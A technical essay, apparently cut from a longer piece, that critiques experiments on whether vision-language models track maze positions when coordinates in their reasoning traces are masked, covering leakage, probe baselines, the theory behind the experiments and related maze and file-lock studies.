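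Sokoban would have been a better test of the claim because its answer is a list of moves, such as "up, up, right, right", with no coordinates. The researchers had already fine-tuned a model on Sokoban traces masked in the same way, but they report probe results only for mazes. A similar test would be to retrain the maze model to answer with moves. If the probe still found nearly every position, the coordinates in the answer could not be the reason for its accuracy. If its accuracy fell back to the level of the pretrained model, the coordinates would probably be the reason for the original result.

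### Other gaps in the experiment

Wu and colleagues don't state whether the models wrote the traces used for probing or received them ready-made. A model with random weights can't write a sensible trace, so that version must have received them, and the fine-tuned version probably did too. A ready-made trace is always correct, so each sentence about a turn or a wall puts the model back on the right route, even if it would have gone wrong on its own. If the implicit format's advantage was slight, the fine-tuned model must have failed on a sizeable share of the test mazes, yet the probe could decode its positions almost perfectly. The model may lose track of its position only when it writes its own trace, or it may always have the right position but sometimes choose the wrong turn. Probing it on its own failed attempts would help to distinguish these explanations.

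It is also unclear which mazes the probing traces came from. The 80–20 split ensures that the probe is tested on hidden states it was not trained on, but the mazes may not have been new to the model. If they came from the 8,448 training mazes, the model had probably seen each one many times with its answer and might have recalled the path from memory. The description of the split also leaves unclear whether each trace went entirely to one side or placeholders from the same trace ended up on both. In the second case, the probe could have been tested on a cell whose coordinates it had already learned from a neighbouring placeholder in the same trace.

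Several comparisons that would help to interpret the near-perfect score are missing:

- The researchers did not measure how well the masked coordinates can be predicted from the remaining text alone.
- They did not report accuracy separately for the start, the goal and the cells in between.
- They did not probe the model trained on visible coordinates. If it did equally well on masked traces, the improvement would come from maze training in general, and masking would have little to do with it.
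- They did not edit the hidden states to see whether the model's moves would change.
- They did not test mazes of any other size.

The experiment also leaves open whether the ability to generate images matters. On three of the other tasks, Wu and colleagues compared BAGEL with Qwen2.5-VL, which is built on the same language model and can read images but not generate them. The two performed about equally well when they reasoned in words. The comparison did not include mazes, and it did not use probes, though the researchers say they would like to study this.

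Wu and colleagues posted the paper on 27 January 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICLR lists it with essentially the same abstract. In June 2026, the release list in their public repository included the test questions and scoring scripts, but not the training traces, the fine-tuned models or the probe code. Other researchers can therefore test new models on the same 480 mazes, but to repeat the probing they would have to write their own traces and fine-tune BAGEL again.

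## Choosing a task and measuring what the remaining text gives away

Researchers who write their own traces can choose a task and a mask that make the result easier to interpret. The main problem is leakage, which is information about a masked value that remains in the text, the picture or the step number. For example, a probe that predicts the row at a placeholder may be relying only on an earlier remark about the top boundary. The 20% accuracy expected from guessing among five rows or columns is therefore too low a baseline. Researchers should compare the probe with the best score that the leftover information allows.

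### What the task needs

The probe needs labels, so a program has to compute the true state at every step. Grid worlds make this easy. As *SVoT* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out, they have discrete state variables and deterministic moves, so each state follows from the previous state and the action taken: $s_i = f(s_{i-1}, a_i)$. For prose, someone has to write a simulator. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* used one for stories in which people carry objects between rooms. The simulator's labels agreed with all 11,000 answers supplied with one of the two sets of stories.

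The state also has to change often enough that the starting state is a poor guess. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) measures this with a "stateless" baseline, which ignores every update and answers from the initial state. In one task, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the question is whether one of them is to the left or right of another. The baseline was always correct before the first swap, but only 48% of the time after one swap and between 39% and 61% of the time after more swaps, which is about what guessing would give.

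Finally, the model must not be able to copy the state from its input. In an example story from *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026), Dora puts a book into a basket, and the model has to say where the book is. The basket is the only container in the story, so the model can answer by copying the word. Potapov (2026) similarly notes in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* that giving the true position after every move would break a long maze route into separate one-step problems. One set of his tasks therefore gives only the starting map and up to eight moves, and asks for the final position.

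A value can be a fair test even if the text fully determines it, as long as the model has to combine several steps to get it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built such a task from four files that are each locked or unlocked. The first message states whether each file is locked. Later messages report that a background job has toggled a particular file's lock, but don't give the new value. Replaying the history always gives the right answer, while copying the last written value gives the wrong one after a single toggle.

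The table compares this task with the three others.

| Task | True state | When it changes | What a model could copy or count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | One cell | At every move | Start and goal from the picture, some rows and columns from remarks about boundaries |
| Sokoban | The player's cell and the box's cell | The player's at every successful move, the box's only after a push | Starting cells from the picture, then distances from the text |
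| Toggled locks | Locked or unlocked, for each of four files | One random file after every second command | The last written value |
| Narrated object locations | A room or "unknown", for each of three objects | When somebody picks up an object whose place was unknown, or carries it to another room | The room in the current sentence |

Of the four tasks, toggled locks are the best at ruling out copying, but most locks stay unchanged. In one set of 1,600 cases from Qwen3-8B, 1,140 had no toggle since the last written value, so copying that value was usually right. Cases with an odd number of toggles, where copying gives the wrong answer, need a separate score.

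Sokoban's prose gives away more than a maze's, even though Sokoban looks harder because it has two positions to track. The example trace from Wu and colleagues includes instructions to "move up twice" and later to push the box right twice. Since the picture shows the starting cells, a model can get every later position by counting. The maze trace gives no distances, so a model can't do the same there.

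In the narrated stories, Mary might pick up a football in the kitchen and walk to the garden. The football is now in the garden, although the last sentence doesn't mention it. Its location is therefore a good test, but Mary's is not, because the sentence states it. The probe's position also matters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found, in a task about the contents of boxes, that models gathered the state of a box only after the phrase that queried it. A probe at the end of an earlier sentence could miss a state that the model would compute when queried. Masked traces may avoid this problem, since words like "I am now at" come just before the placeholder and serve much the same purpose as a question.

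### Eleven blanks in one maze trace

The maze example in Wu and colleagues' paper is short enough that the leakage can be counted by hand. With columns numbered from the left and rows from the top, its path goes through the cells (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 3), (2, 3), (2, 4), (1, 4) and (1, 5). Masking the eleven coordinates before the closing list would hide 22 values. The table shows which of these values a reader could work out exactly from the words before each blank.

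| Blank | What it stands for | Cell | Fixed by earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | (2, 1) | – |
| 2 | Goal | (1, 5) | – |
| 3 | Start, again | (2, 1) | – |
| 4 | End of the move right | (3, 1) | Row |
| 5 | The same cell, as the new position | (3, 1) | Row |
| 6 | End of the move down | (3, 3) | – |
| 7 | End of a later move left | (1, 4) | – |
| 8 | The same cell, as the new position | (1, 4) | Column |
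| 9 | End of the last move down | (1, 5) | Column |
| 10 | Final position | (1, 5) | Column and row |
| 11 | Goal, again | (1, 5) | Column and row |

In the text before blank 4, the top boundary blocks the way up from the start, so the start is in the top row, and a move to the right stays there. Between blanks 7 and 8, the boundary blocks the way left, so the traveller is in the first column, and the move down doesn't change that. The phrase "lower-left corner" just after blank 2 gives the goal's location. By blank 10, the trace also includes a remark that the traveller seems to be at the goal, so both values are fixed at blanks 10 and 11.

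That makes eight values. Guessing the other 14 at one in five gives

$$8 + \frac{14}{5} = 10.8 \text{ of } 22 \approx 49\%$$

compared with 20% for guessing everything. This is an illustration from one abridged trace in the visual format, not a measured baseline. The skipped steps could move the figure either way. A careful reader would also do better than guess at some of the 14. The trace places the start in the "upper-left area" with a wall, and apparently not the boundary, on its left, so column two is the likeliest. The row at blank 9 is arguably fixed as well, because the trace has just described the traveller as directly above the goal and about to go down. Counting it would raise the total to 53%.

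The picture also shows the start and the goal. Only seven of the 22 values belong to other cells and cannot be determined from earlier words: the column at blanks 4 and 5, both values at blanks 6 and 7, and the row at blank 8. A probe could score 75% by getting the other 15 right and guessing these seven.

Wu and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect, so it must have been right about most values of this harder kind too. Leaked words alone are unlikely to explain that accuracy, but they do reduce how much of it must come from the model's own tracking. They matter even more for the pretrained model, whose score was above chance but well short of perfect.

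### What to mask besides the coordinates

Wu and colleagues masked only the coordinates. The obvious next candidates for masking are region words such as "lower-left corner" and remarks about the boundary. If only the region words were removed from the sample, the boundary remarks would still fix six of the eight values. Removing only the boundary remarks would leave five fixed. Removing both would leave none fixed, and the trace would still make sense if "the boundary blocks the way left" became "the way left is closed".

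Direction phrases such as "I will go down" carry information from one blank to the next, though they don't fix a value by themselves. For example, a traveller in the top row who moves right is still in the top row. Masking these phrases would reduce leakage further, but it would also remove the decisions from the trace, and researchers need those later to see whether editing a position changes the next move. It is probably better to keep the directions and measure how much they reveal about the masked values.

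The final list of waypoints comes after all the placeholders, so it cannot reveal the masked coordinates while the model processes a trace. It does still affect training. Replacing it with a list of moves, as in Sokoban, would remove that effect, as long as the moves don't have to include distances.

A mask also has to catch positions written in other ways. The Sokoban example gives the box's position as a pair of numbers and then repeats it as "row 1, column 2". A program that searches for pairs in brackets would miss the second version. Language models wrote or reworded many of these traces, so a person needs to read a sample of the masked text.

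Even the length of a mask can reveal the value it hides. Of the five coordinate values in the sample maze, only 83 has two digits, so if every digit had its own placeholder, a two-digit blank would always mean 83. Ten of the 22 hidden values are 83. Guessing at random among the other four values would get three of the remaining 12 right on average, for a score of 13 out of 22, or 59%, without using the surrounding text. Replacing each coordinate pair with a single placeholder avoids this. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024), a study of running totals in arithmetic, took a similar precaution by probing hidden states only at operator tokens, such as plus signs, because the hidden states at number tokens would also contain the numbers themselves.

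The alternative is to vary the number of placeholders at random, independently of the hidden value. This makes a blank's position in the text a less reliable guide to the step number. But it also varies how much computation the model can do, which makes accuracy harder to compare.

The last choice is when to mask. Wu and colleagues masked the training traces, so the model had thousands of examples from which to learn what to store at a placeholder. Researchers could instead train a model on full traces and mask them only for the test. If the position were still decodable, the model could not have learned to keep it at the placeholders during maze training, since it had never seen one there. A failure to decode it would be harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar symbol might have confused the model. Running both versions requires one extra fine-tuned model, which the accuracy comparison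 needs anyway.

### Baselines for the probe

The hand count shows where leakage comes from, but a real baseline needs a classifier trained on many traces. The simplest kind uses only the text, and it should use only the words before each placeholder, since those are the words available to the model. The words in the whole sample trace fix 14 values instead of eight, so using all of them would make the baseline unfairly high.

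*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used this control for probes that identify what a stretch of reasoning does, such as breaking a problem into parts. Its text classifiers used word frequencies and had the same labels and data split as the probes. The probes did better overall in all three models. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, where the wording is so stereotyped that the text classifier did slightly better on one measure. Maze traces built from templates could easily have the same problem. In the lock task, a word-frequency classifier nearly matched the probes, with an accuracy of 0.77 against 0.79.

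Word frequencies ignore order, though, and order matters in a maze trace, where "right" may be the direction the traveller moves or the direction a wall blocks. A language model fine-tuned to fill in the blanks from the preceding text, without the picture, would be a stronger baseline. If it did well by adding up moves, it would be tracking state too, so it matters which values it predicts correctly as well as how many.

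Researchers can test how much the picture contributes by replacing it with a blank image and probing again. They should train a new probe, since the original might fail just because the blank image produces unusual hidden states. If the new probe does as well as the original, the text alone provided enough information.

Swapping the image is more informative. The model reads a trace from one maze with the picture of another, and the probe shows which maze its hidden states match. Mouseli and Moayedi ran a comparable test on text by reversing every visible statement about a file's lock in 300 prompts per file. They scored the model's answers on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always the wrong way round. For one file the score fell from 0.93 to 0.17, so the answers mostly followed the written statements.

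It would be better to build pairs of mazes that share the same masked trace, because a second maze picked at random would contradict the text, which would mention walls where the picture has corridors. In the sample, the traveller goes right along the top row until a wall stops the way in column three. A second maze could have that wall one column further on, with the other walls adjusted to keep every sentence true. The columns at blanks 4, 5 and 6 would then differ between the two mazes, while the words and step numbers stayed the same. Anything that ignores the picture must give the same answer for both mazes, so it can be right about at most half of these values. This is the only control here that accounts for both the text and the step number.

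The step number still deserves its own baseline, because it is easy to compute and can predict the answers surprisingly well. For example, a rule could read the start and goal from the picture, then answer with the start at blanks 1, 3, 4 and 5 and with the goal everywhere else. On the sample trace it gets 16 of the 22 values right, or 73%, without following the route. The rule is tailored to this trace, but traces from one template put their blanks in much the same order, so a classifier could learn something similar. One check is to score the probe separately at different stages of the trace. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* did this for each fifth of the reasoning and found scores between 0.92 and 0.97 on the same scale as above, so its probes did more than detect how far the reasoning had got.

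All these classifiers, and the probe itself, must be tested on mazes absent from their training data. Ten of the eleven blanks in the sample share their cell with at least one other blank. If blanks were split 80–20 at random, and a test blank shared its cell with one other, there would be an 80% chance that the other was in the training set. For the goal, which appears four times, the chance that at least one of the other three was in the training set would be over 99%.

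*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question because hidden states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) likewise keeps whole sequences together, using 1,638 to train its probes and 410 to test them. For mazes, keeping each trace together may not be enough, because several traces can share the same walls. Lei and colleagues pair every training map with five sequences of moves, and they test on maps that the model has not seen. Small mazes can also repeat by chance, so duplicates need to be removed before the split.

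The results then need separate scores for values that the text fixes and values that it doesn't, because an average can hide large differences, as the lock study shows. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that differed only in the opening value of one lock, and checked whether a classifier gave the higher "locked" score to the history in which the file was now locked. The word-frequency classifier was right on all 122 pairs in which nothing had toggled the lock, and wrong on all 122 in which one toggle had reversed it. Probes on Qwen3-8B's activations were right on 51% of the toggled pairs at the best layer tested, which is no better than chance.

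*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* similarly separates steps where a state changes from steps where it persists. Among decoders whose scores don't use later sentences, the best one found people's locations about equally well on both (99.6% for changes and 98.5% for persistence). The equivalent in a maze trace is to separate the first mention of a new cell from its repetition in the next sentence.

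It also helps to count a cell as correct only if both values are right, as Potapov does for predicted positions. In the sample, the earlier words fix both values at two blanks, one value at four blanks and neither at five. Guessing the rest gives

$$2 + \frac{4}{5} + \frac{5}{25} = 3 \text{ of } 11 \approx 27\%$$

compared with 4% for guessing everything. That leaves a probe more room to show that it has found something the words don't contain, and the clearest place to look is the five blanks between the start and the goal.

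## What a change in accuracy does and does not show

If a model trained on masked traces solves fewer mazes than one trained on full traces, the coordinates were useful. The masked model may still track the position internally, but too unreliably to use, or it may have needed more training with placeholders. If the masked model does equally well, it doesn't need the coordinates, but it may not be tracking the position at all.

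A claim that two models perform "equally well" also needs a margin. With 480 test mazes and a score near 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so two separately tested models could differ by nearly six points through chance alone. Since both models attempt the same mazes, a better comparison counts the mazes that only one of them solves. If there are 40 of these, split 23 to 17, the six-maze lead is about one standard deviation, which is weak evidence that one model is better. The 40 disagreements can also reveal different strengths that equal totals would hide.

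### Two sources of error

Wu and colleagues derive a formula for what masking can change. It compares $p$, the distribution of ideal traces and answers, with $p_\theta$, the distribution that the trained model produces. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows when $q$ gives a low probability to something that is common under $p$.

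The derivation takes two steps. The first replaces the gap between answers $A$ with the gap between whole outputs, meaning the trace $R$ together with the answer. That gap is at least as large, because two models can write different traces and still give the same answers. The second step writes the probability of an output as a product. Each reasoning step $r_i$ has a probability given everything before it, $R_i$, and each observation $o_i$ has a probability given $\tilde R_i$, which is $R_i$ plus the step $r_i$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for a question $Q$ and images $I$:

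$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A\mid Q,I)\,\|\,p_\theta(A\mid Q,I)\big)\;\le\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(r_i\mid R_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(r_i\mid R_i)\big)}_{\text{reasoning error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(o_i\mid\tilde R_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(o_i\mid\tilde R_i)\big)}_{\text{world-modelling error}}$$

Theorem 1 distinguishes reasoning errors from world-modelling errors. In a maze, a model makes a reasoning error if it goes left where the ideal trace goes down, and a world-modelling error if it writes (246, 328) after a move that ends at (246, 246).

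Masking removes the second sum, because the correct token is always the same placeholder. But the first sum may grow, because the model must choose each move without seeing the coordinates. Equal accuracy can therefore mean that both effects are small or that they cancel. A masked model could even score higher while choosing its moves less reliably, because its own wrong coordinates no longer mislead it.

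The formula gives only a loose upper limit. Suppose the ideal traces use two wordings equally often, and the model uses one of them 90% of the time. The gap between traces is then about 0.51 in natural-log units, but the gap between answers is zero if both wordings lead to the same route.

### A path of three moves

How much the first sum grows depends on how much information the coordinates add to the rest of the trace. Wu and colleagues measure this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their Theorem 2 shows that the benefit of written observations can't exceed the information they give about the state, or the information about the state that the next step requires.

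Corollary 1 proves that the written state adds no information when the observations show the state completely and every move has only one possible result. The first three moves of the sample maze show why. The traveller starts at $s_0 = (2, 1)$ and goes right, down and left, each time until the next stopping point. Let $f$ be the rule that gives the cell where a move ends:

$$s_1=f(s_0,\text{right})=(3,1),\quad s_2=f(s_1,\text{down})=(3,3),\quad s_3=f(s_2,\text{left})=(2,3)$$

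Substituting each line into the next gives

$$s_3=f(f(f(s_0,\text{right}),\text{down}),\text{left})$$

The picture shows the start and the walls, and the masked text still gives the directions. Together they leave exactly one possible value for each position. In the notation of the theorem, the information that the three written positions add about the fourth move is

$$\mathbb{I}(o_{1:3};r_4\mid o_0,r_{0:3})\;\le\;\mathbb{H}(s_{1:3}\mid o_0,r_{0:3})=0$$

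where $o_0$ is the picture, $r_0$ is the question and $\mathbb{H}$ is the remaining uncertainty.

Both conditions matter. If someone knew the start and the directions but couldn't see the walls, there would be 36 possible sequences of stopping points, and the coordinates would identify the right one. If the floor were slippery and the traveller sometimes slid one cell too far, the coordinates would show when that had happened, which no one could work out from the picture and the directions.

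A value can be useful even if it adds no information. The product of two twenty-digit numbers is fully determined by those numbers, but writing it down saves the reader from calculating it. The corollary sets no limit on how much computation the reader of the trace can do, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and finite training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that explicit world modelling brings no extra benefit "given sufficient data and model capacity". In a maze with a single route, the picture determines the entire solution, so by the corollary's measure the whole trace is redundant, including the directions, but a model might still need it.

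### Three accounts of equal accuracy

At least three different processes could let a masked model match the original:

- **Running position.** At each placeholder, the model updates the previous position using the latest move.
- **Recomputation.** The model keeps no position, but works it out from the start and all the moves so far whenever it needs it.
- **Route from the picture.** The model finds the whole path while processing the image, and the trace is decoration that it has learned to write before the answer.

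A model has an implicit world model in the full sense only if it keeps a running position. A model that recomputes the position comes close, since it still has the correct position when it needs it, but it doesn't carry that position from step to step. Finding the route from the picture takes some knowledge of mazes, but the model doesn't have to track a traveller.

Accuracy on ordinary test mazes can't distinguish between these accounts, because all three predict that masking does little harm. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, describes this as a general problem with research on reasoning. Many experiments change the content of the visible text, the way hidden states develop and the amount of step-by-step computation all at once, so their results fit explanations based on any of the three. Masking has a mild form of this problem, because a coordinate pair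 normally takes more tokens than a single placeholder, so masking also slightly reduces the computation available to the model. Wang considers hidden states the best default explanation of reasoning, but treats evidence from probes alone as only suggestive.

The accounts do make different predictions about less ordinary tests.

| Test | Running position | Recomputation | Route from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
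| Ask for a later turning point before the trace begins | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| Insert a wrong turn into the trace | The next move suits the new cell | The next move suits the new cell | The next move follows the original route |
| Hide the text before the latest placeholder, but not the picture | Little change | The position is lost | Little change, if the model still knows how far along the route it is |
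| See where mistakes begin | One wrong position carries over to later blanks | A mistake at one blank need not recur at the next | The route is wrong from the start |

A model could also combine these processes, for example by planning a route from the picture and then checking each step against a running position. Its results would then fall between the columns.

### Keeping the path and removing the prose

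The opposite experiment removes the prose and keeps the positions. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, compared four kinds of maze trace:

- prose that describes the route in compass directions
- prose with the pixel coordinates of each cell
- prose with coordinates and a line drawn on the picture after each attempt
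- the path alone, as a list of grid cells with no explanation

In the last format, the trace and the answer are the same thing.

The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved fewer than 10% of four-by-four mazes before fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each kind of trace, using 8,000 traces per copy. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on another 20,000 mazes for up to 1,000 steps, rewarding paths that reached the goal without crossing a wall.

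Every fine-tuned copy reached 100% on its training mazes, which ranged from 4×4 to 6×6. The copy that drew lines needed about half as many reinforcement-learning steps as the one that used compass directions, but its final accuracy was no higher. The copy that wrote only the path started from a higher score and learned faster than either. It also did best on mazes larger than any in its training, both on 7×7 mazes after training on sizes up to 6×6 and on 10×10 mazes after training on sizes up to 9×9. The line-drawing copy stopped improving after about 800 steps and stayed behind.

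The advantage of short traces extended to other tasks. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, a model that wrote only its moves improved from 20% to 90%. On a nine-piece jigsaw, a model that wrote only the order of the pieces improved from 0% to 76%. On V\*, a test of finding details in photographs, a model that answered directly scored 85.9%, a model that first cropped the image scored 83.3%, and the model before training scored 72.3%.

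Du and colleagues conclude that a model can reason "implicitly" with its own spatial representations. Their shortest format is weak evidence that the model tracks a position it hasn't written down, though, because the format includes every cell on the path. The model can read the last cell from the text and add the next one. The result does show that the model can do without the prose around the positions, at least after this much training.

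Their compass-direction format is closer to masking, since the instructions for writing those traces ruled out coordinates. It ended up with about the same accuracy as the format with coordinates, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' later result. But the two formats also differ in wording and in how they treat wrong turns, so this comparison is less controlled than masking. The two papers also share an author, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

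When every format scores 100%, as here, accuracy also can't show a difference between the models, however differently they work. The formats still differed on larger mazes and in how quickly the models learned. A masking study could likewise compare the two kinds of trace on unseen maze sizes, or after training on a few hundred examples instead of several thousand.

### Traces copied from another maze

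An even stranger result comes from traces about the wrong maze. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from random weights to solve 30-by-30 mazes given as text. The traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each step gives a cell's coordinates, its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance from the goal, so the traces consist almost entirely of written state.

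The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its correct solution but came with the search record of an unrelated maze. Each training set had 500,000 examples and each test set had 1,000 mazes. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | Single route | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
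| Single route | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Training models to write a trace raised accuracy on single-route mazes from 10% to about 80%, and it made little difference whether the trace was related to the maze. On the other kinds of maze, irrelevant traces worked much better than correct ones. Models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, but they still then gave the right path.

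The models trained on correct traces didn't depend closely on them either. On single-route mazes, 97.7% of their correct solutions followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment with problems harder than any in training, accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the correct solutions had a valid trace. After reinforcement learning, the random-wall model's accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace dropped from 81.1% to 43.4%.

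This makes a drop in accuracy harder to interpret. The irrelevant traces show that the model doesn't need the written search, although the first two scores in the table, 10.0% and 79.9%, would suggest that it does if seen alone. The benefit must come from something else. It may come from the extra computation that additional tokens allow, which researchers have also tested with meaningless filler. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, speculate that the tokens act as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. They object to users reading such traces as explanations, but they don't dispute that the tokens help the model.

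Consistency seems to matter too. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled a small share of the traces, accuracy fell. It recovered as the share grew, and with every trace shuffled it matched or exceeded its original level. A mask that missed some of the coordinates could lower accuracy in a similar way, because the model would learn from a mixture of two formats. The drop might then come from the mixture rather than from the missing positions.

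These results make it more credible that BAGEL finds the route through a masked maze from the picture. If a small model can solve a maze after writing out the search for a different one, BAGEL might also be able to solve one without using its trace. The two models differ a lot, but the researchers report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on the same kinds of trace. One way to test this would be to shuffle the masked traces among the mazes and fine-tune BAGEL again. If accuracy held up, BAGEL would not need maze-specific information from either the coordinates or the prose. If it collapsed, the model would need at least the directions and the remarks about walls.

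### A task where written reasoning matters

Mouseli and Moayedi's lock task meets both conditions of Corollary 1, because the full history stays in the prompt and replaying it gives every current lock. Written reasoning therefore adds no information, but removing it still greatly reduces accuracy.

The model operates a small file system with three log files and a report. It must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and end with the report locked. It gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns, and can use a turn to check whether a file is locked. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B for 500 episodes per condition and Qwen3.5-9B for 300, with reasoning switched on or off in the same model. They counted how many attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

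Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of attempts without reasoning and in 1.4% to 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The models also completed the task more often when they reasoned, so caution alone doesn't explain the drop. Violations fell at every size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

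Most of the benefit came from reasoning when making the decision. For Qwen3-8B, this cut violations by 20.9 percentage points even with all earlier reasoning deleted, and keeping that reasoning cut them by only another 0.5 points. Earlier reasoning was more useful in sixteen-turn episodes, where it lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped a model that wasn't currently reasoning, but it can go out of date. In 75 cases, earlier reasoning correctly described a file as unlocked, and a toggle then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of these cases, only slightly fewer than the 36 without a toggle. With fresh reasoning, the toggle reduced the number of moves from 52 to 21.

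#### What could replace the reasoning

To find out what made the reasoning useful, the researchers took 400 saved points in the task for each model and changed only the text before the next command. The table gives the share of attempts that broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% (21 of 43) | 40.4% (21 of 52) |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in the model's own reasoning | 46.6% (27 of 58) | 39.6% (21 of 53) |
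| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 40.0% (10 of 25) |
| A correct table of every lock and location | 31.7% (32 of 101) | 15.6% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% (3 of 52) | 4.3% (2 of 46) |

Dots did not improve accuracy, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit here. Irrelevant traces did help in the mazes, but those models had trained on such traces, whereas the Qwen models had not trained on dots.

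The table of locks is the more surprising failure. It contains exactly the information that tracking would produce, placed right before the command, and the model could repeat it almost perfectly when asked. The model still moved files that the table listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked locks 18 times instead of 155 and moved files 148 times instead of 79, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32 even though the rate per attempt fell.

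#### Reasoning from the wrong history

The researchers also built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43. Changing only the history changed the move in at most two pairs, so the command depended much more on the reasoning text than on the history.

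The same thing happened for Qwen3-8B when the lock had been toggled once, so that the model had to work out in its reasoning a value that no message stated. In 122 such pairs, the model moved the locked file 4 times with its own reasoning and 39 times with the swapped reasoning. In 303 pairs with Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, the model's own reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 but didn't increase moves of the unlocked one, and swapping the reasoning made little difference.

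In 337 traces from the two models, the researchers reversed only the statements about whether the file was locked. This changed whether the model moved the file in just one case. One edited trace called a file "unlocked (don't touch)", and the model left it alone. By that point the model seemed to rely much more on its written conclusion about what to do than on the stated lock status.

#### Answers about the state

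Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether each file was locked, and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last written value was still correct. When toggles had made that value wrong, it scored 0.28, so it tended to give the outdated value. With its own reasoning, it scored 0.77 on these cases. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on them with or without reasoning.

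Qwen3-8B's large drop in performance without reasoning is mostly not a failure to track whether a file is locked. In its runs without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last written value was "locked" and that hadn't been toggled since. The model's answers about the lock were nearly perfect in such cases, but it moved the files anyway. Copying activations between paired prompts also showed that the answer about the lock and the choice of command depended on different parts of the prompt.

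### Why the locks need reasoning and the mazes don't need coordinates

In both tasks, the written text adds no information that the model lacks, yet removing it has very different effects. The main reason is probably that the experiments remove different things. Switching off reasoning in the lock task removes the whole argument, including the step from "this file is locked" to "so I should leave it alone". Masking a maze trace removes only the coordinates and leaves the sentences that rule out blocked directions and choose the next move.

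Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning both updates the state and connects it to a permitted command. A masked maze trace still makes that connection in plain words. The table of locks updates the state but doesn't connect it to a command, and it doesn't come close to replacing the reasoning. The edit that reversed only the stated locks is the nearest equivalent of masking in the lock task, and like masking it had almost no effect on what the model did. However, the edit was made after the reasoning was complete, so the model may still have needed those statements to reach its conclusion.

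The models also differed in training. BAGEL could learn to manage without coordinates from thousands of masked traces, but the Qwen models were not trained on the lock task, so they had no chance to learn to choose safe commands directly. With enough examples, the Qwen models might need much less written reasoning, as the vision model did when it learned to write only the path.

A fairer comparison would treat the two tasks alike. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-8B on its own successful reasoning with every lock value masked, so that a sentence like "beta.log is ▢, so I will leave it" kept its conclusion. They could also fine-tune BAGEL on maze traces that kept the coordinates but left out the choice of direction. If the conclusions account for most of the benefit of the reasoning, the masked lock traces should still prevent most violations. The maze result is harder to predict, because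 successive coordinates reveal the direction of each move.

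## Whether models compute at tokens that carry no content

Masking replaces a coordinate with a token that carries no content. The model still computes a hidden state for that token at every layer, and later tokens can attend to those states. Researchers call such a token a filler token, or a pause token if they add a special symbol for the purpose. Using dots as filler didn't help the models in the lock study, but other models do use filler tokens.

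### More room but no more steps

Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, in a model with $L$ layers. Since attention is causal, each hidden state depends only on the layer below, at the same token and earlier ones:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L$$

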